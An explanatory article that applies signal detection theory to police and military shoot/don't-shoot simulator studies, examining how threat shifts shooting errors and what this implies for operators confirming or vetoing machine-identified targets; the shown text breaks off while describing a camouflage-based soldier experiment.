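# How threat and time pressure change decisions to shoot in simulators, and what this predicts for people who approve or veto machine-identified targets

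## The decision to shoot and how its errors are measured

Shoot/don't-shoot experiments test how people decide whether to fire at another person. The participant, often a police officer or a soldier, sees a series of figures and has to shoot the hostile ones and spare the rest, often with less than a second to respond. Hostile figures carry a gun or wear the enemy's uniform, while harmless ones may hold a phone or wear similar clothing to the enemy's. Real shootings are rare, and each one gives an investigator a single decision that can't be repeated. In a simulator, an experimenter can show the same person a hundred figures, know the right answer for each, and change one condition at a time.

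Threat is one such condition. Some experimenters create self-threat, the prospect of pain or injury to the participant, by punishing wrong decisions with electric shocks or setting up a device that shoots back. If people shoot more harmless figures under such a threat, fear may have made it harder for them to tell a phone from a gun, or they may see as well as ever but be readier to fire when in doubt. Practice in recognizing weapons should help with the first problem but may do little for the second. The two explanations also lead to different predictions for people who work far from the target, such as an operator who approves or stops attacks on targets identified by a computer and who may be short of time but in no danger.

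### Four outcomes

Each trial has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the target is hostile and whether the participant shoots. Shooting a hostile target is a hit, and failing to shoot one is a miss. Shooting a non-hostile person is a false alarm, and holding fire on one is a correct rejection. Police researchers often use plainer labels for these outcomes. For example, the 2026 review *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* uses the terms correct and erroneous shooting, and correct and erroneous non-shooting.

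Describing how someone did takes only two numbers, the share of hostile targets they shot and the share of harmless ones they shot, but both are needed. A person who shoots 95% of hostile targets fails to shoot the other 5%, and a person who shoots 12% of harmless ones spares 88%. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows the problem with using one number through the example of a memory test on 25 faces, all of which the participant has studied. Someone who answers "yes" to every face scores 100% and may remember none of them. A range drill with only armed targets has the same flaw, because anyone who fires at everything gets full marks.

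Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other, and waiting for more evidence is risky. *Shoot or Don't Shoot*, a study of police cadets, cites an experiment in which suspects with a gun pointed at the ground took 360 milliseconds on average to raise it, aim and fire. Officers who already had their guns aimed at the suspect took 380 milliseconds from the suspect's first movement to shoot back. An attacker can therefore fire before an officer who waits for certainty, even if the officer's gun is already aimed.

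### Kinds of simulator

The simplest simulator is a keyboard game called the first-person shooter task. Harman, Zhang and Greening (2019), in *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making*, regard it as probably the closest laboratory analogue to a consequential police decision. The version in *Experimental sleep loss, racial bias, and the decision criterion to shoot* is typical. One to four empty street scenes appear for half a second to a second each, and then a man appears holding a revolver, a pistol, a can, a camera, a phone or a wallet. The participant presses Q to shoot or P to hold fire, and the decision counts only if it comes within 630 milliseconds of the man's appearance. This limit is called the response window. Participants complete 16 practice trials and then 100 real ones, half of them with an armed man.

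Such games are cheap to run and yield many decisions per person, but they leave out much of a real encounter. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* lists some of the gaps: participants are never in danger, the gun is the only thing that matters, and there is a key for "don't shoot", which has no obvious counterpart in the street because not shooting takes no separate action. Some versions drop the second key. *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects* used a keyboard copy of a test that Nieuwenhuys and colleagues had built for police officers. A picture appears in a left or right window for 500 milliseconds, and the participant presses the key for that side if the person has a gun and does nothing otherwise. The set has 24 pictures, ten of them with a gun.

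On a video range, participants face filmed, roughly life-size actors and fire a real or converted weapon at the screen. Virtual reality replaces the film with computer-generated figures that can react. Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, put soldiers with rifles on a vibrating platform surrounded by five display panels. A figure in camouflage walked toward them, and the pattern on its uniform determined whether they should shoot it or let it pass.

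In the most lifelike format, an officer and a role player act out a traffic stop or a domestic call. Both carry converted pistols that fire marking rounds, small capsules of colored soap or paint that sting on impact. Each scenario takes minutes to stage and usually contains one or two moments at which somebody might shoot. The most realistic simulators therefore tend to give the fewest decisions per person, and the statistics of the two errors are very sensitive to that number.

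### Evidence, sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is the standard way of separating how well people tell things apart from how willing they are to say yes. It starts from the fact that perception is noisy. The same small weight feels heavier on some lifts than on others, so a slightly lighter weight will sometimes feel like the heavier of the two. On this view, a person who then picks the wrong weight is reporting what they felt, not guessing.

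Suppose each figure, whether holding a gun or a phone, gives the participant an impression of hostility that could be expressed as a number. Hostile figures produce higher numbers on average, but the numbers vary because the light is poor, the hand is half hidden or attention has drifted. A plot of how often each number occurs would show two overlapping bell-shaped curves, with the one for hostile targets further to the right. Cantelon and colleagues deliberately produced that kind of overlap by layering friendly and enemy camouflage patterns. At the hardest setting, an enemy wore 51% enemy pattern and 49% friendly pattern, so there was still a right answer, but even a soldier with excellent eyesight would often miss it.

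Participants cannot see which curve an impression came from, so they have to settle on a cut-off, called the criterion, and shoot whenever the impression is stronger than that. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which the two curves are two standard deviations apart (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely values scatter) and the cut-off is half a standard deviation to the left of the midpoint. The hit rate is the share of the right-hand curve above the cut-off, about 93%, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the left-hand curve above it, about 31%. Both rates rise if the cut-off moves left and fall if it moves right. More hits with fewer false alarms are possible only if the curves overlap less.

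The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is the measure of sensitivity. Its symbol is d′, pronounced "d-prime", and the formula is

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(97.7%) is about 2, and percentages below 50 come out negative. The reasoning behind the formula is short. A hit rate of 84% means that the cut-off lies one standard deviation below the middle of the hostile curve. A false-alarm rate of 16% means that it lies one standard deviation above the middle of the non-hostile curve. The two middles must then be two standard deviations apart, and d′ is 2. A person who cannot tell the targets apart at all has a d′ of 0.

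The position of the criterion has a formula of its own:

c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

c is the distance from the cut-off to the midpoint between the curves, so it is 0 when the cut-off is at the midpoint. A negative value means that the person fires on less evidence, which psychologists call a liberal criterion, and a positive value means a conservative one. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign when calculating c, so a negative value in one paper can mean the opposite of a negative value in another.

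Percent correct, the more familiar measure, mixes sensitivity (d′) with bias (c). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares a person with 84% hits and 16% false alarms to a person with 98% hits and 50% false alarms. Both have a d′ of 2, and they differ only in c, which is 0 for the first and −1 for the second. But the first scores 84% correct and the second 74%, which makes the first seem better at discriminating.

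The remedy for errors depends on whether d′ or the criterion has changed. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and according to Stanislaw and Todorov the usual cause is a change in criterion, so remedies for failing perception would not work. In shooting tasks, too, one measure can change without the other. *Deep-Breathing Biofeedback Trainability in a Virtual-Reality Action Game* reports that police trainers' d′ rose steadily over a run of sessions while their criterion stayed equally conservative, and that most of their errors were misses.

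Evidence-accumulation models account for time, which the theory leaves out. In these models, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold that triggers a response.

### The same false alarms, two explanations

A hypothetical officer works through a long series of targets twice, once in safety and once under threat of a shock. In safety, the officer shoots 95% of the hostile targets (hits) and 12% of the others (false alarms). Under threat, the false-alarm rate rises to 18%. We also need to know the hit rate under threat to interpret this rise.

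| Condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 95% | 12% | 2.82 | −0.23 |
| Threat, hits unchanged | 95% | 18% | 2.56 | −0.36 |
| Threat, hits rise | 97.2% | 18% | 2.82 | −0.49 |

If hits stay at 95%, d′ falls from 2.82 to 2.56, and the officer has become worse at telling hostile targets from harmless ones. If hits rise to 97.2%, d′ is unchanged, and the officer tells them apart as well as before but shoots on less evidence. Percent correct falls in both cases (with equal numbers of hostile and harmless targets, from 91.5% to 88.5% in the first and 89.6% in the second), so a report that "accuracy fell under threat" doesn't show which change occurred.

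In the c column, the value moves from −0.23 to −0.36 even though hits are unchanged and the officer may have done nothing differently. These figures could arise if the non-hostile curve moved toward the hostile one while the cut-off stayed where it was. The midpoint between the curves would move in the same direction by half as much, leaving the cut-off further to its left. A more negative c is therefore weak evidence of greater willingness to shoot unless d′ has held steady.

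### Two points of hit rate

The result in this example depends entirely on the difference between hit rates of 95% and 97.2%. A given change in hit rate moves z more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. An increase of 2.2 percentage points adds about 0.26 to z when it starts from 95%, but only about 0.06 when it starts from 50%. Most people in shooting tasks with clear targets have hit rates near 100%, so very small differences in hit rate have a very large effect on z.

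The keyboard task with 100 trials includes 50 armed men, so a rise in the hit rate from 95% to 97.2% is about one more hit. If a participant's true hit rate is 95%, the measured rate typically varies by about three percentage points either way by chance, and reducing this to one point would take around 475 armed targets. A rise this small usually can't be detected in a single participant, though it may be detectable in a group. Even then, a study that finds more false alarms and "no significant change" in hits has not shown a loss of sensitivity, because it could easily have missed a two-point rise in hits.

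d′ can't be calculated for a person who hits every hostile target but shoots some harmless ones, because the z of 100% is infinite. Researchers handle this by slightly adjusting the scores. The most common correction, Stanislaw and Todorov write, replaces a perfect rate with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of targets, which turns 50 out of 50 into 99%. They add that it gives biased estimates of sensitivity, and that adding half a hit and half a false alarm to everyone's counts, and one trial to each total, may work better. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content*, which applied d′ and c to a shooter task, used a ceiling of 1 − 1/(n + 1), or 98% for 50 targets. Using 99% instead of 98% changes d′ by 0.26, as much as the whole supposed effect of threat in the invented example.

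Correcting extreme hit and false-alarm rates the same way in every condition can still bias the measure of sensitivity. If someone shoots every hostile target in safety and then lowers their criterion for shooting under threat, their false-alarm rate rises but their hit rate cannot. The formula then gives a lower sensitivity even though the person's ability to tell targets apart has not changed. Easy tasks therefore bias results toward the conclusion that threat impairs discrimination. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recommends changing the procedure, since extreme rates often indicate that the task is too easy or has too few trials.

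Pooling decisions across people can also make d′ appear to fall. Suppose two officers in safety each have 84% hits and 16% false alarms, a d′ of 2. Under threat, one shoots more readily, with 98% hits and 50% false alarms, and the other less readily, with 50% and 2%. Each still has a d′ of 2, so neither has become worse at telling targets apart, but pooling their decisions gives rates of 74% and 26% and a d′ of about 1.3. Stanislaw and Todorov accept pooling only for people with similar criteria and similar sensitivity. Researchers can instead compute d′ for each person and average the results, but then the small number of trials per person is again a problem for the estimate.

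These calculations also assume that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Researchers cannot test this with a yes/no task unless participants also rate their confidence. In the example, a hostile curve a quarter wider than the other would cause a modest error. A shift in criterion alone would raise hits to 96.8% instead of 97.2%, and d′ would appear to drop by about 0.05.

### The best criterion

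A lower criterion for shooting under threat is sometimes the right response rather than a loss of composure. *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (Lynn and Barrett, 2014) shows that adding the harms and benefits of each outcome turns the theory from a way of scoring decisions into a model of the best possible decision.

Two things besides the evidence matter to that decision. One is the base rate, the share of the people encountered who are in fact hostile. The other is how bad each error is compared with the correct action toward the same target. For any impression there is a likelihood ratio, the height of the hostile curve at that point divided by the height of the non-hostile curve. A ratio of 3 means that an impression of this strength is three times as likely to come from a hostile target as from a harmless one. The best policy is to shoot when the ratio exceeds

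β* = [P(non-hostile) / P(hostile)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

where P stands for the proportion of each kind of target. The rule follows from comparing expected costs. Shooting is the better bet when the chance that the person is hostile, times the cost of a miss, is greater than the chance that the person is harmless, times the cost of a false alarm. To get from β* to a position for the cut-off, divide its natural logarithm by sensitivity: c* = ln(β*)/d′.

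If half of the invented officer's targets are hostile, the best c depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, β* is 1 and the best c is 0. If a miss is twice as bad, β* is 0.5 and the best c is about −0.25, very close to the officer's criterion in safety. If a miss is four times as bad, the best c is about −0.49, which was the officer's criterion under threat, when hits rose to 97.2%. So if the threat of a shock makes a miss twice as bad as before, an officer who adjusts perfectly will shoot about 50% more harmless people.

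Over 10,000 encounters, half of them hostile, the old criterion gives 250 misses and 600 false alarms, and the new one gives 142 misses and 900 false alarms. If a miss is counted as four times as bad as a false alarm, the change lowers the weighted total of errors from 1,600 to 1,468. If a miss is counted as only twice as bad, the change raises the total from 1,100 to 1,184. Cantelon and colleagues similarly argue that a liberal criterion may be adaptive in a dangerous setting because a missed threat can have dire consequences.

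The formula does not determine how much weight each error should get. An officer may give their own injury four times the weight of a stranger's death, while a court or a commander may weigh the two quite differently. The best criterion by the officer's weights can therefore be far too low by everyone else's standards.

Base rates can matter even more than costs. In the standard keyboard task half the men are armed, whereas Harman and colleagues note that the vast majority of police encounters end without violence on either side. If one person in ten is hostile, d′ stays at 2.82 and the two errors are equally costly, the best c is +0.78. An ideal officer would then shoot 74% of hostile people and between 1% and 2% of the others. Even if a miss is four times as costly as a false alarm, c should be +0.29. A criterion that works well in a simulator where half the men are armed would therefore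 be reckless on an ordinary patrol. The odds can also change from one target to the next, so any information about them, including a machine's advice, shifts the best criterion.

Because sensitivity (d′) is in the formula's denominator, people who are worse at telling targets apart should rely more on base rates and on how serious each kind of error is. If threat did reduce an officer's sensitivity, and misses were the more serious error, the officer would also have good reason to lower the criterion. The two effects may therefore occur together, and finding one does not rule out the other.

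### Confirming and vetoing

In the military case, a computer system may classify a person or object as a target and pass this machine identification to a human for a decision. In a confirm arrangement, the attack goes ahead only if the human approves it, while in a veto arrangement it goes ahead unless the human stops it. US policy has a counterpart to each. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. The system may find, track, identify and prioritize candidates, and the operator can select a whole group at once, such as a particular formation of tanks. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets by itself, but the operator can intervene and end the engagement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these two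 categories to the popular phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop".

These definitions date from 2023. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the secretary of defense about safeguards in case a revision curtailed operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

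Whether approving or vetoing targets, an operator can make the same two errors as an officer on a range, letting a hostile target go or allowing an attack on a harmless one, so d′ and c apply without change. Operators often face time pressure too. Some operator-supervised systems, for example, defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, which leave little time to think. The Department of Defense exempts these systems from its senior review if they engage only equipment and not people. An operator aboard a ship under attack also faces self-threat, unlike one thousands of miles away.

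The simulators resemble the confirm arrangement more closely than the veto arrangement, because no shot is fired unless the participant pulls the trigger. The difference between the two arrangements matters most when time runs out. If an operator judges as well as the invented officer does in safety, but fails to answer in time on one case in ten, whatever the target, the effect depends on what happens by default. In a confirm arrangement, every lapse means no attack, so hits fall from 95% to 85.5% and false alarms from 12% to 10.8%. In a veto arrangement, every lapse lets the attack through, so hits rise to 95.5% and false alarms to 20.8%. The operator's judgment has not changed, but an analyst who fed the veto figures into the formulas would get a d′ of 2.51 and a c of −0.44, and might well conclude that the operator had become less discerning and more willing to attack.

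## Dutch police officers facing a cannon that fires back

The invented officer's false-alarm rates, 12% in safety and 18% under threat, are close to those of real police officers in a Dutch experiment, which Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) describe in *Shoot or Don't Shoot? Why Police Officers Are More Inclined to Shoot When They're Anxious*. (A separate study of police cadets has a title that opens with the same words.) Thirty-six officers faced filmed suspects twice, once with a cannon that could shoot back at them and once with the cannon off. They shot more surrendering suspects when the cannon was on. The researchers attribute this to anxious officers acting on what they expect to see, not to where they look.

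### Aiming at an opponent who shoots back

The same group first studied marksmanship. Oudejans had 17 officers shoot at cardboard targets and at a live opponent who sometimes fired back with colored-soap cartridges. The officers shot worse against the opponent, according to *Facing the fear*, a review of pressure training for musicians. But that comparison changed both the target and the threat. In a pilot study, *Effects of anxiety on handgun shooting behavior of police officers* (2010), the officers faced an opponent in both conditions, and only the threatening opponent shot back.

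Seven officers took part, with an average of 3.4 years of service. Against the threatening opponent they acted faster, shot less accurately and made themselves smaller. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* reports that blinks rose from 1.03 to 3.10 per trial, and the share of time the officers had their eyes closed rose from 0.65% to 2.63%. They were also more likely to turn their backs on the opponent while reloading. Much of this makes sense for someone trying not to get hurt, even though it worsens their aim. The closed eyes alone probably explain little of the lost accuracy, unless the officers blinked just as they fired.

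In *Training with anxiety*, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) found the same loss of accuracy before any practice in a larger study of 27 officers. *Effects of Coping-Related Traits and Psychophysiological Stress Responses*, a study of police recruits, notes that anxious officers in the research group's marksmanship experiments also looked more at the opponent's gun or face, and shot worse although they reported trying harder.

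These exercises tested aim, and the officers did not have to work out whether the opponent was hostile. The results therefore can't show whether threat changes sensitivity (d′) or the criterion (c), because measuring either requires some suspects to be harmless.

### The cannon

The 36 officers had an average age of almost 38 and nearly 15 years of service, and all were licensed to carry a firearm on duty. *The Anxiety Bias*, a newsletter's detailed summary of the paper, describes the set-up. Each officer stood five meters from a six-meter-wide screen on which life-size suspects suddenly appeared from behind objects. The officer used a Walther P5, a police pistol, which fired blanks and carried a laser to record where it was pointing. The officer had to shoot suspects who drew a gun and fired, but hold fire when suspects showed empty hands and surrendered.

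Every officer went through 48 trials with the cannon on and 48 with it off. The order varied between officers so that practice and fatigue would not favor one condition. The cannon used air pressure to fire 15-millimeter-wide plastic projectiles at the officer's legs. It fired only on trials with an armed suspect and hit each officer five to seven times. When it was off, it stayed in place, and the experimenters told the officers it would not fire.

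The cannon raised officers' reported anxiety, reported mental effort and heart rate by more than chance would explain. The effect was clearer on how officers felt than on their bodies. Leaving aside stable differences between officers, the cannon accounted for about half of the variance in reported anxiety, 27% in reported mental effort and 14% in heart rate.

| Measure | Cannon off | Cannon on |
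|---|---|---|
| Surrendering suspects shot (false alarms) | 11.81% | 18.29% |
| Response time when shooting armed suspects | 493 ms | 467 ms |
| Shot accuracy | 83.71% | 78.14% |
| Time spent looking at armed suspects, correct trials | 394 ms | 372 ms |

Summaries of the experiment describe the rise in false alarms differently. *The Anxiety Bias* gives the higher rate both as about 18% and as roughly one in five, while *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* gives the exact percentages but calls the 55% rise "nearly doubling". If half of the suspects surrendered, each officer faced 24 such suspects per condition. The percentages then correspond to 102 wrongful shots out of 864 with the cannon off and 158 with it on, an average of about three and a little over four per officer.

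Shot accuracy measures marksmanship, not the hit rate of signal detection theory. An officer who fires at an armed suspect and misses the body has still made the right decision, so the fall in shot accuracy from 83.71% to 78.14% repeats the earlier findings about aim.

### "Response bias" without a criterion

Nieuwenhuys and colleagues write in their abstract that anxious officers showed "a response bias toward shooting". In signal detection theory that would mean a lower criterion, but they appear to have inferred the bias from the pattern of errors without calculating d′ or c. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* lists shooting sensitivity and threshold among the measures of two later studies, but not of this one. *The Anxiety Bias* also argues from the pattern, in which officers could still deal with armed suspects almost as well as before, but their errors with surrendering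 suspects rose steeply.

As with the invented officer, that pattern establishes a bias only if hits rose too. A rise in the hit rate from 98% to 99% would be enough to hold d′ steady. With 24 armed suspects per officer, that is about nine fewer misses across all 36 officers. So "largely preserved" performance against armed suspects fits either explanation.

The response times are better evidence. In an evidence-accumulation model, a person who has become worse at telling targets apart gathers useful evidence more slowly, and should make more errors and take longer over correct shots. A person who needs less evidence before shooting should make more wrongful shots and fire sooner. The officers fired 26 milliseconds sooner at armed suspects, which fits the second explanation. But an officer who fires sooner has seen less, and so may tell targets apart less well at the moment of the shot even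 if their eyesight and judgment are intact. A change in willingness to shoot can therefore cause a real fall in measured sensitivity.

Experiments with electric shocks further support this interpretation, because threat did change the hit rate in them. *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight* reports two studies, of 22 and 54 participants, in which an opponent drew either a gun or a phone. Under threat of shock, both groups correctly shot more of the armed opponents. The larger group also shot more of those with phones, while the smaller group showed no clear change. *Neural patterns of threat response in adolescents* reports that adolescents doing the same task behaved like the larger group. When safe, they were better at holding fire than at shooting, but this reversed under threat. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher under threat, which is hard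 to reconcile with a general loss of ability to tell guns from phones.

A lower criterion for shooting is therefore the more likely explanation for the Dutch officers' results. This is an inference based partly on other people doing a different task, and the officers may also have lost some sensitivity.

### Looking and expecting

Nieuwenhuys and colleagues also asked why anxious officers are more inclined to shoot. Threat might draw the eyes to the wrong place, or make them jump around, so that officers miss a suspect's empty hands. To test this, the researchers fitted 20 of the 36 officers with mobile eye trackers and compared how they scanned the scene before a suspect appeared, how soon they first fixed their eyes on the suspect and how long they kept them there. The only significant difference was that, under threat, officers looked at armed suspects for 22 milliseconds less before shooting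 them, about as much as their responses had sped up.

The second piece of evidence was that wrongful shots came sooner than correct ones, by about 100 milliseconds according to *The Anxiety Bias*. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* gives a gap of about 80, with wrongful shots at about 380 milliseconds and correct ones at 461. (The 461 is lower than the average for correct shots in either condition, so it presumably comes from only some of the officers or trials.) Pulling a trigger takes time, so an officer who fired at 380 milliseconds had decided well before that, probably without seeing what was in the suspect's hands. Many officers said afterward that with the cannon on, the first sight of a suspect was often enough to make them shoot.

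The researchers conclude from this that the officers looked at the same things as before but responded to an expectation of threat. *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012) reports similar evidence from a knife-attack experiment, in which officers under high threat shot an approaching suspect earlier although their estimates of distance had not changed.

The eye-tracking evidence is weaker than it may seem. With 20 officers, the study could easily have missed a modest change in gaze. The researchers point out that suspects who pop up from behind objects leave little time to choose where to look, so anxiety may affect gaze more in slower encounters, as it did in their marksmanship studies. An eye tracker also records where officers look but not what they notice, so two officers could stare at the same hand and only one might notice that it is empty.

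Wrongful shots were faster than correct ones by about the same margin when the cannon was off. Early shooting therefore explains how officers come to shoot surrendering suspects with or without the cannon, and the cannon seems to have produced more errors of the same kind. Some gap would arise even in officers with no particular expectation, because an officer who is slower to shoot has time to see the empty hands and stop, so the shots fired at surrendering suspects will mostly be early ones. In *Effects of Threat and Sleep Deprivation on Action Tendencies and Response Inhibition*, van Peer, Gladwin and Nieuwenhuys (2018) also found that wrongful shots were faster than correct ones at both levels of threat, though threat did not make wrongful shots more frequent in their experiment.

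### Attentional control theory

The paper explains the stronger expectation with attentional control theory, which the psychologist Michael Eysenck and colleagues set out in 2007. In this theory, a goal-directed system focuses attention on what the person is trying to do, such as checking a suspect's hands, while a stimulus-driven system responds to whatever is conspicuous or alarming. Anxiety shifts the balance toward the second system, so threats get priority and the person finds it harder to hold back a response they have already prepared. People can make up for some of this by trying harder, which would explain why performance sometimes stays the same while reported effort rises.

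The argument has three steps when applied to the cannon. First, anxiety weakens the front of the brain's control over impulses and makes the amygdala, a region involved in detecting threat, more active. The officer then expects danger more strongly and becomes more sensitive to signs of it. Finally, it takes less to trigger shooting, the response that goes with the fear, which is effectively a lower criterion.

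Nieuwenhuys and colleagues measured anxiety, effort, heart rate, gaze and shots, so the theory's claims about the brain come from other research. The theory can also fit quite different results. The group cited it both when anxious officers blinked more and aimed worse and when gaze stayed the same and only the decisions changed. It would be more informative if it predicted which result to expect in a given task.

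### When delay hurts

Another possible explanation, less favorable to the theory but more favorable to the officers, is that they were trying to avoid pain. With the cannon on, responding slowly to an armed suspect might hurt, whereas shooting a surrendering suspect brought no pain in either condition. Someone trying to avoid pain should therefore fire sooner and accept more wrongful shots. Gladwin, Mobius and Vink (2019) describe impulsive responses to threat as this kind of trade, in which a person gains speed, possibly enough to survive, but loses time for more careful thinking.

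The size of the effect is plausible on this view. The formula for the best criterion implies that an officer as discerning as the invented one should shoot about 50% more harmless people if a miss becomes twice as bad, and the Dutch officers shot 55% more. A little fear of a plastic projectile is enough to make a miss twice as bad when its only other consequence is a poor test score.

Counting errors cannot distinguish this account from the authors' own, because the best criterion depends on both the base rate and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that half the suspects are armed. An officer who weighs both errors equally but wrongly believes that two in three suspects are armed will set the same criterion as one who knows the true rate but considers a miss twice as bad as a false alarm. Both will shoot the same people, even though only the first is wrong about how many suspects are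 armed.

Van Peer and colleagues describe the threat in the cannon experiment as unrelated to performance, so firing quickly did not spare an officer any pain. This counts against the rational account, but officers may well have believed that speed helped. It does in real gunfights, and because the cannon hit them only five to seven times, they often shot fast, felt nothing and could credit their speed.

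Van Peer and colleagues ran a more direct test by punishing wrongful shots as well. They tested 52 students, 28 of whom had slept five hours a night for three nights. On each trial, one of two opponents drew a gun or a phone, and the student had 800 milliseconds to shoot if it was a gun. If the student was too slow, the opponent shot them. If the student shot an opponent holding a phone, a police officer in the background shot the student. Either way, the student heard a burst of noise, loud and unpleasant for one opponent and quiet for the other.

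Students shot the loud-noise opponent faster, but they did not make more false alarms, and their criterion did not measurably shift. Sensitivity was slightly lower under the louder threat, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Van Peer and colleagues suggest that the results may differ from those of the cannon experiment because the students could avoid the noise by performing well. That fits the idea that people under threat lean toward whichever error has the milder consequence, and lean neither way if both are equally bad. Nieuwenhuys was an author of both studies, so the different results don't come from rival research groups with opposing expectations. However, the participants were students hearing noise through headphones rather than police officers risking painful hits to the legs, and guns made up 85% of the draws, so everyone was already inclined to shoot.

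The same experiment suggests that incentives are only part of the explanation. On some trials the opponent drew a gun and then lowered it, and the student had to cancel a shot already under way. The computer adjusted the delay before the gun went down until students failed about half the time, which gave an estimate of how long they needed to stop. They needed longer under high threat, even though failing to stop also brought the noise. Students who were slower to stop also shot more people holding phones. Threat may therefore impair the ability to call off a shot, independently of any decision to take more risks.

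These explanations lead to different predictions for an operator at a screen. If officers fired early to protect themselves, an operator in no danger has no such reason to approve an attack early. If the cannon made officers expect guns, anything else that makes people expect hostility might have a similar effect, including a machine's label on the target. If officers had trouble calling off an action they had prepared, the same trouble would matter most in a veto arrangement, where the operator has to stop an attack.

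### Modest anxiety and calm officers

Nieuwenhuys and colleagues acknowledge that the cannon causes only modest anxiety compared with a real armed encounter, and that even a realistic simulator differs from the street in ways that may matter. The experiment compared only two levels of threat, both mild, so it cannot show whether real danger would produce the same effect on a larger scale. On the street, a wrongful shot also has terrible consequences for everyone involved, including the officer, which should make officers more reluctant to shoot.

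Their other reservation is that the participants were much less anxious by disposition than the general population, judging by a questionnaire that 29 of them appear to have completed. More anxious officers might react more strongly to the cannon, or differently. If most police officers are about as calm as these, the sample represents the police fairly well but conscripts or civilians rather badly. The rise in wrongful shots does seem repeatable, because in the group's later practice study (2015) the rate rose from 9.74% under low threat to 16.51% under high threat.

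## American soldiers shocked for misidentifying friend and foe

The Dutch cannon fired at officers whether or not they had decided correctly, but US Army researchers gave soldiers an electric shock only when they shot a friend or failed to shoot an enemy. In one experiment, soldiers shot more friends when errors brought a shock. In a later experiment with three times as many soldiers, the shock changed neither sensitivity (d′) nor the criterion (c). The later experiment is probably the weaker test, though, because its soldiers reported hardly any more anxiety with the shock than without it and made very few shooting decisions.

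### A shock for either error

Threat of shock is a common way to make people anxious in a laboratory. Participants do the same task with and without the threat, so each person serves as their own comparison. Some experimenters deliver the shocks at random, and participants can't prevent them. Others deliver them only after errors, which is closer to combat, but participants also learn from the shock that they were wrong. Comparing this with a condition without feedback therefore can't separate the effects of pain and information.

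Patton (2013), in *How real is good enough?*, compared the effects of a shock, a life bar and no feedback in a wraparound Army simulator. Participants made more wrong decisions with the shock, a pattern that Patton notes is sometimes called "spray and pray". Patton had expected them to do best with the shock. Later Army experiments compared the shock with a vibration, which gives the same information without the pain.

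Gamble, Vettel and colleagues (2018), in *Different profiles of decision making and physiology under varying levels of stress*, found that 26 military men made more false alarms when errors brought a shock than when they brought a vibration. Spangler, Gamble and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-Individual Variability in Vagal Control Is Associated With Response Inhibition Under Stress*, appear to describe the same experiment in more detail. They recruited 33 infantrymen and members of special reaction teams. Equipment faults reduced the sample to 26, and they dropped one more man as an outlier.

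The soldiers stood among five large screens showing a quarry and held an M-4 rifle converted to fire a laser. A tone signaled where to look, and two figures appeared from behind objects for two seconds. In half the trials both were friends, with raised hands or harmless objects, and in the other half one of them held a black pistol. Each soldier saw 128 pairs with the shock and 128 with the vibration.

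Soldiers fired on 12% of the trials that showed only friends with the vibration, and on 16% with the shock. This rise in the false-alarm rate amounts to two to three trials per soldier, and a difference this consistent would rarely arise by chance. The rate started at almost the same level in the cannon experiment but rose more there.

Spangler and colleagues attribute the change to weaker response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action. It could also reflect a lower criterion for shooting, since a rise in hits from, say, 90% to 93%, or about two more per soldier, would keep d′ constant. The lower criterion seems the likelier explanation, and Cantelon and colleagues cite this experiment among those in which shock lowered the criterion.

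A wish to avoid pain explains this result less easily than it explains the cannon's effect. Both errors brought the same shock and half of the trials contained an armed figure, so a soldier who cared only about avoiding shocks should have set c at 0. Shooting more readily would have reduced shocks only for soldiers who had been too reluctant before. But according to Cantelon and colleagues, many of Patton's participants said in interviews that they shot at every target because they thought this gave them a better chance of not being "shot". They seem to have treated the shock as enemy fire, even though it was also a penalty for shooting the wrong person.

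Gamble and colleagues interpret the soldiers' behavior as adaptive, a sign of ingrained training that needs little deliberate control. They base this partly on a rise under the shock in high-frequency heart rate variability, the quick beat-to-beat variation that reflects the vagus nerve's calming influence. Threat of shock usually lowers heart rate variability, so the soldiers did not show the expected stress response. But everyone in the experiment was in the military, so it cannot show that training was the cause. Shooting more friends was also not obviously adaptive when doing so was punished with a shock, unless the soldiers also shot at least as many additional foes.

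### Blended camouflage

Cantelon and colleagues asked whether unclear targets would worsen the effect of threat. They expected soldiers under threat to treat an ambiguous figure as an enemy until they had evidence otherwise. The 79 soldiers, all men, with an average age of 23, came in on two consecutive mornings, once for the shock and once for the vibration.

*Methods for eliciting and measuring behavioral and physiological consequences of stress* (2023) describes the task. A figure appeared 50 to 100 meters away and approached at about one meter per second, its rifle pointing at the ground, while gunshots, explosions and helicopters sounded in the background. The soldier used the figure's camouflage to judge whether it was friend or foe, either fired or pressed a button to let it pass, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The only time limit was that the figure would eventually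 reach a red line across the scene, which took a long time.

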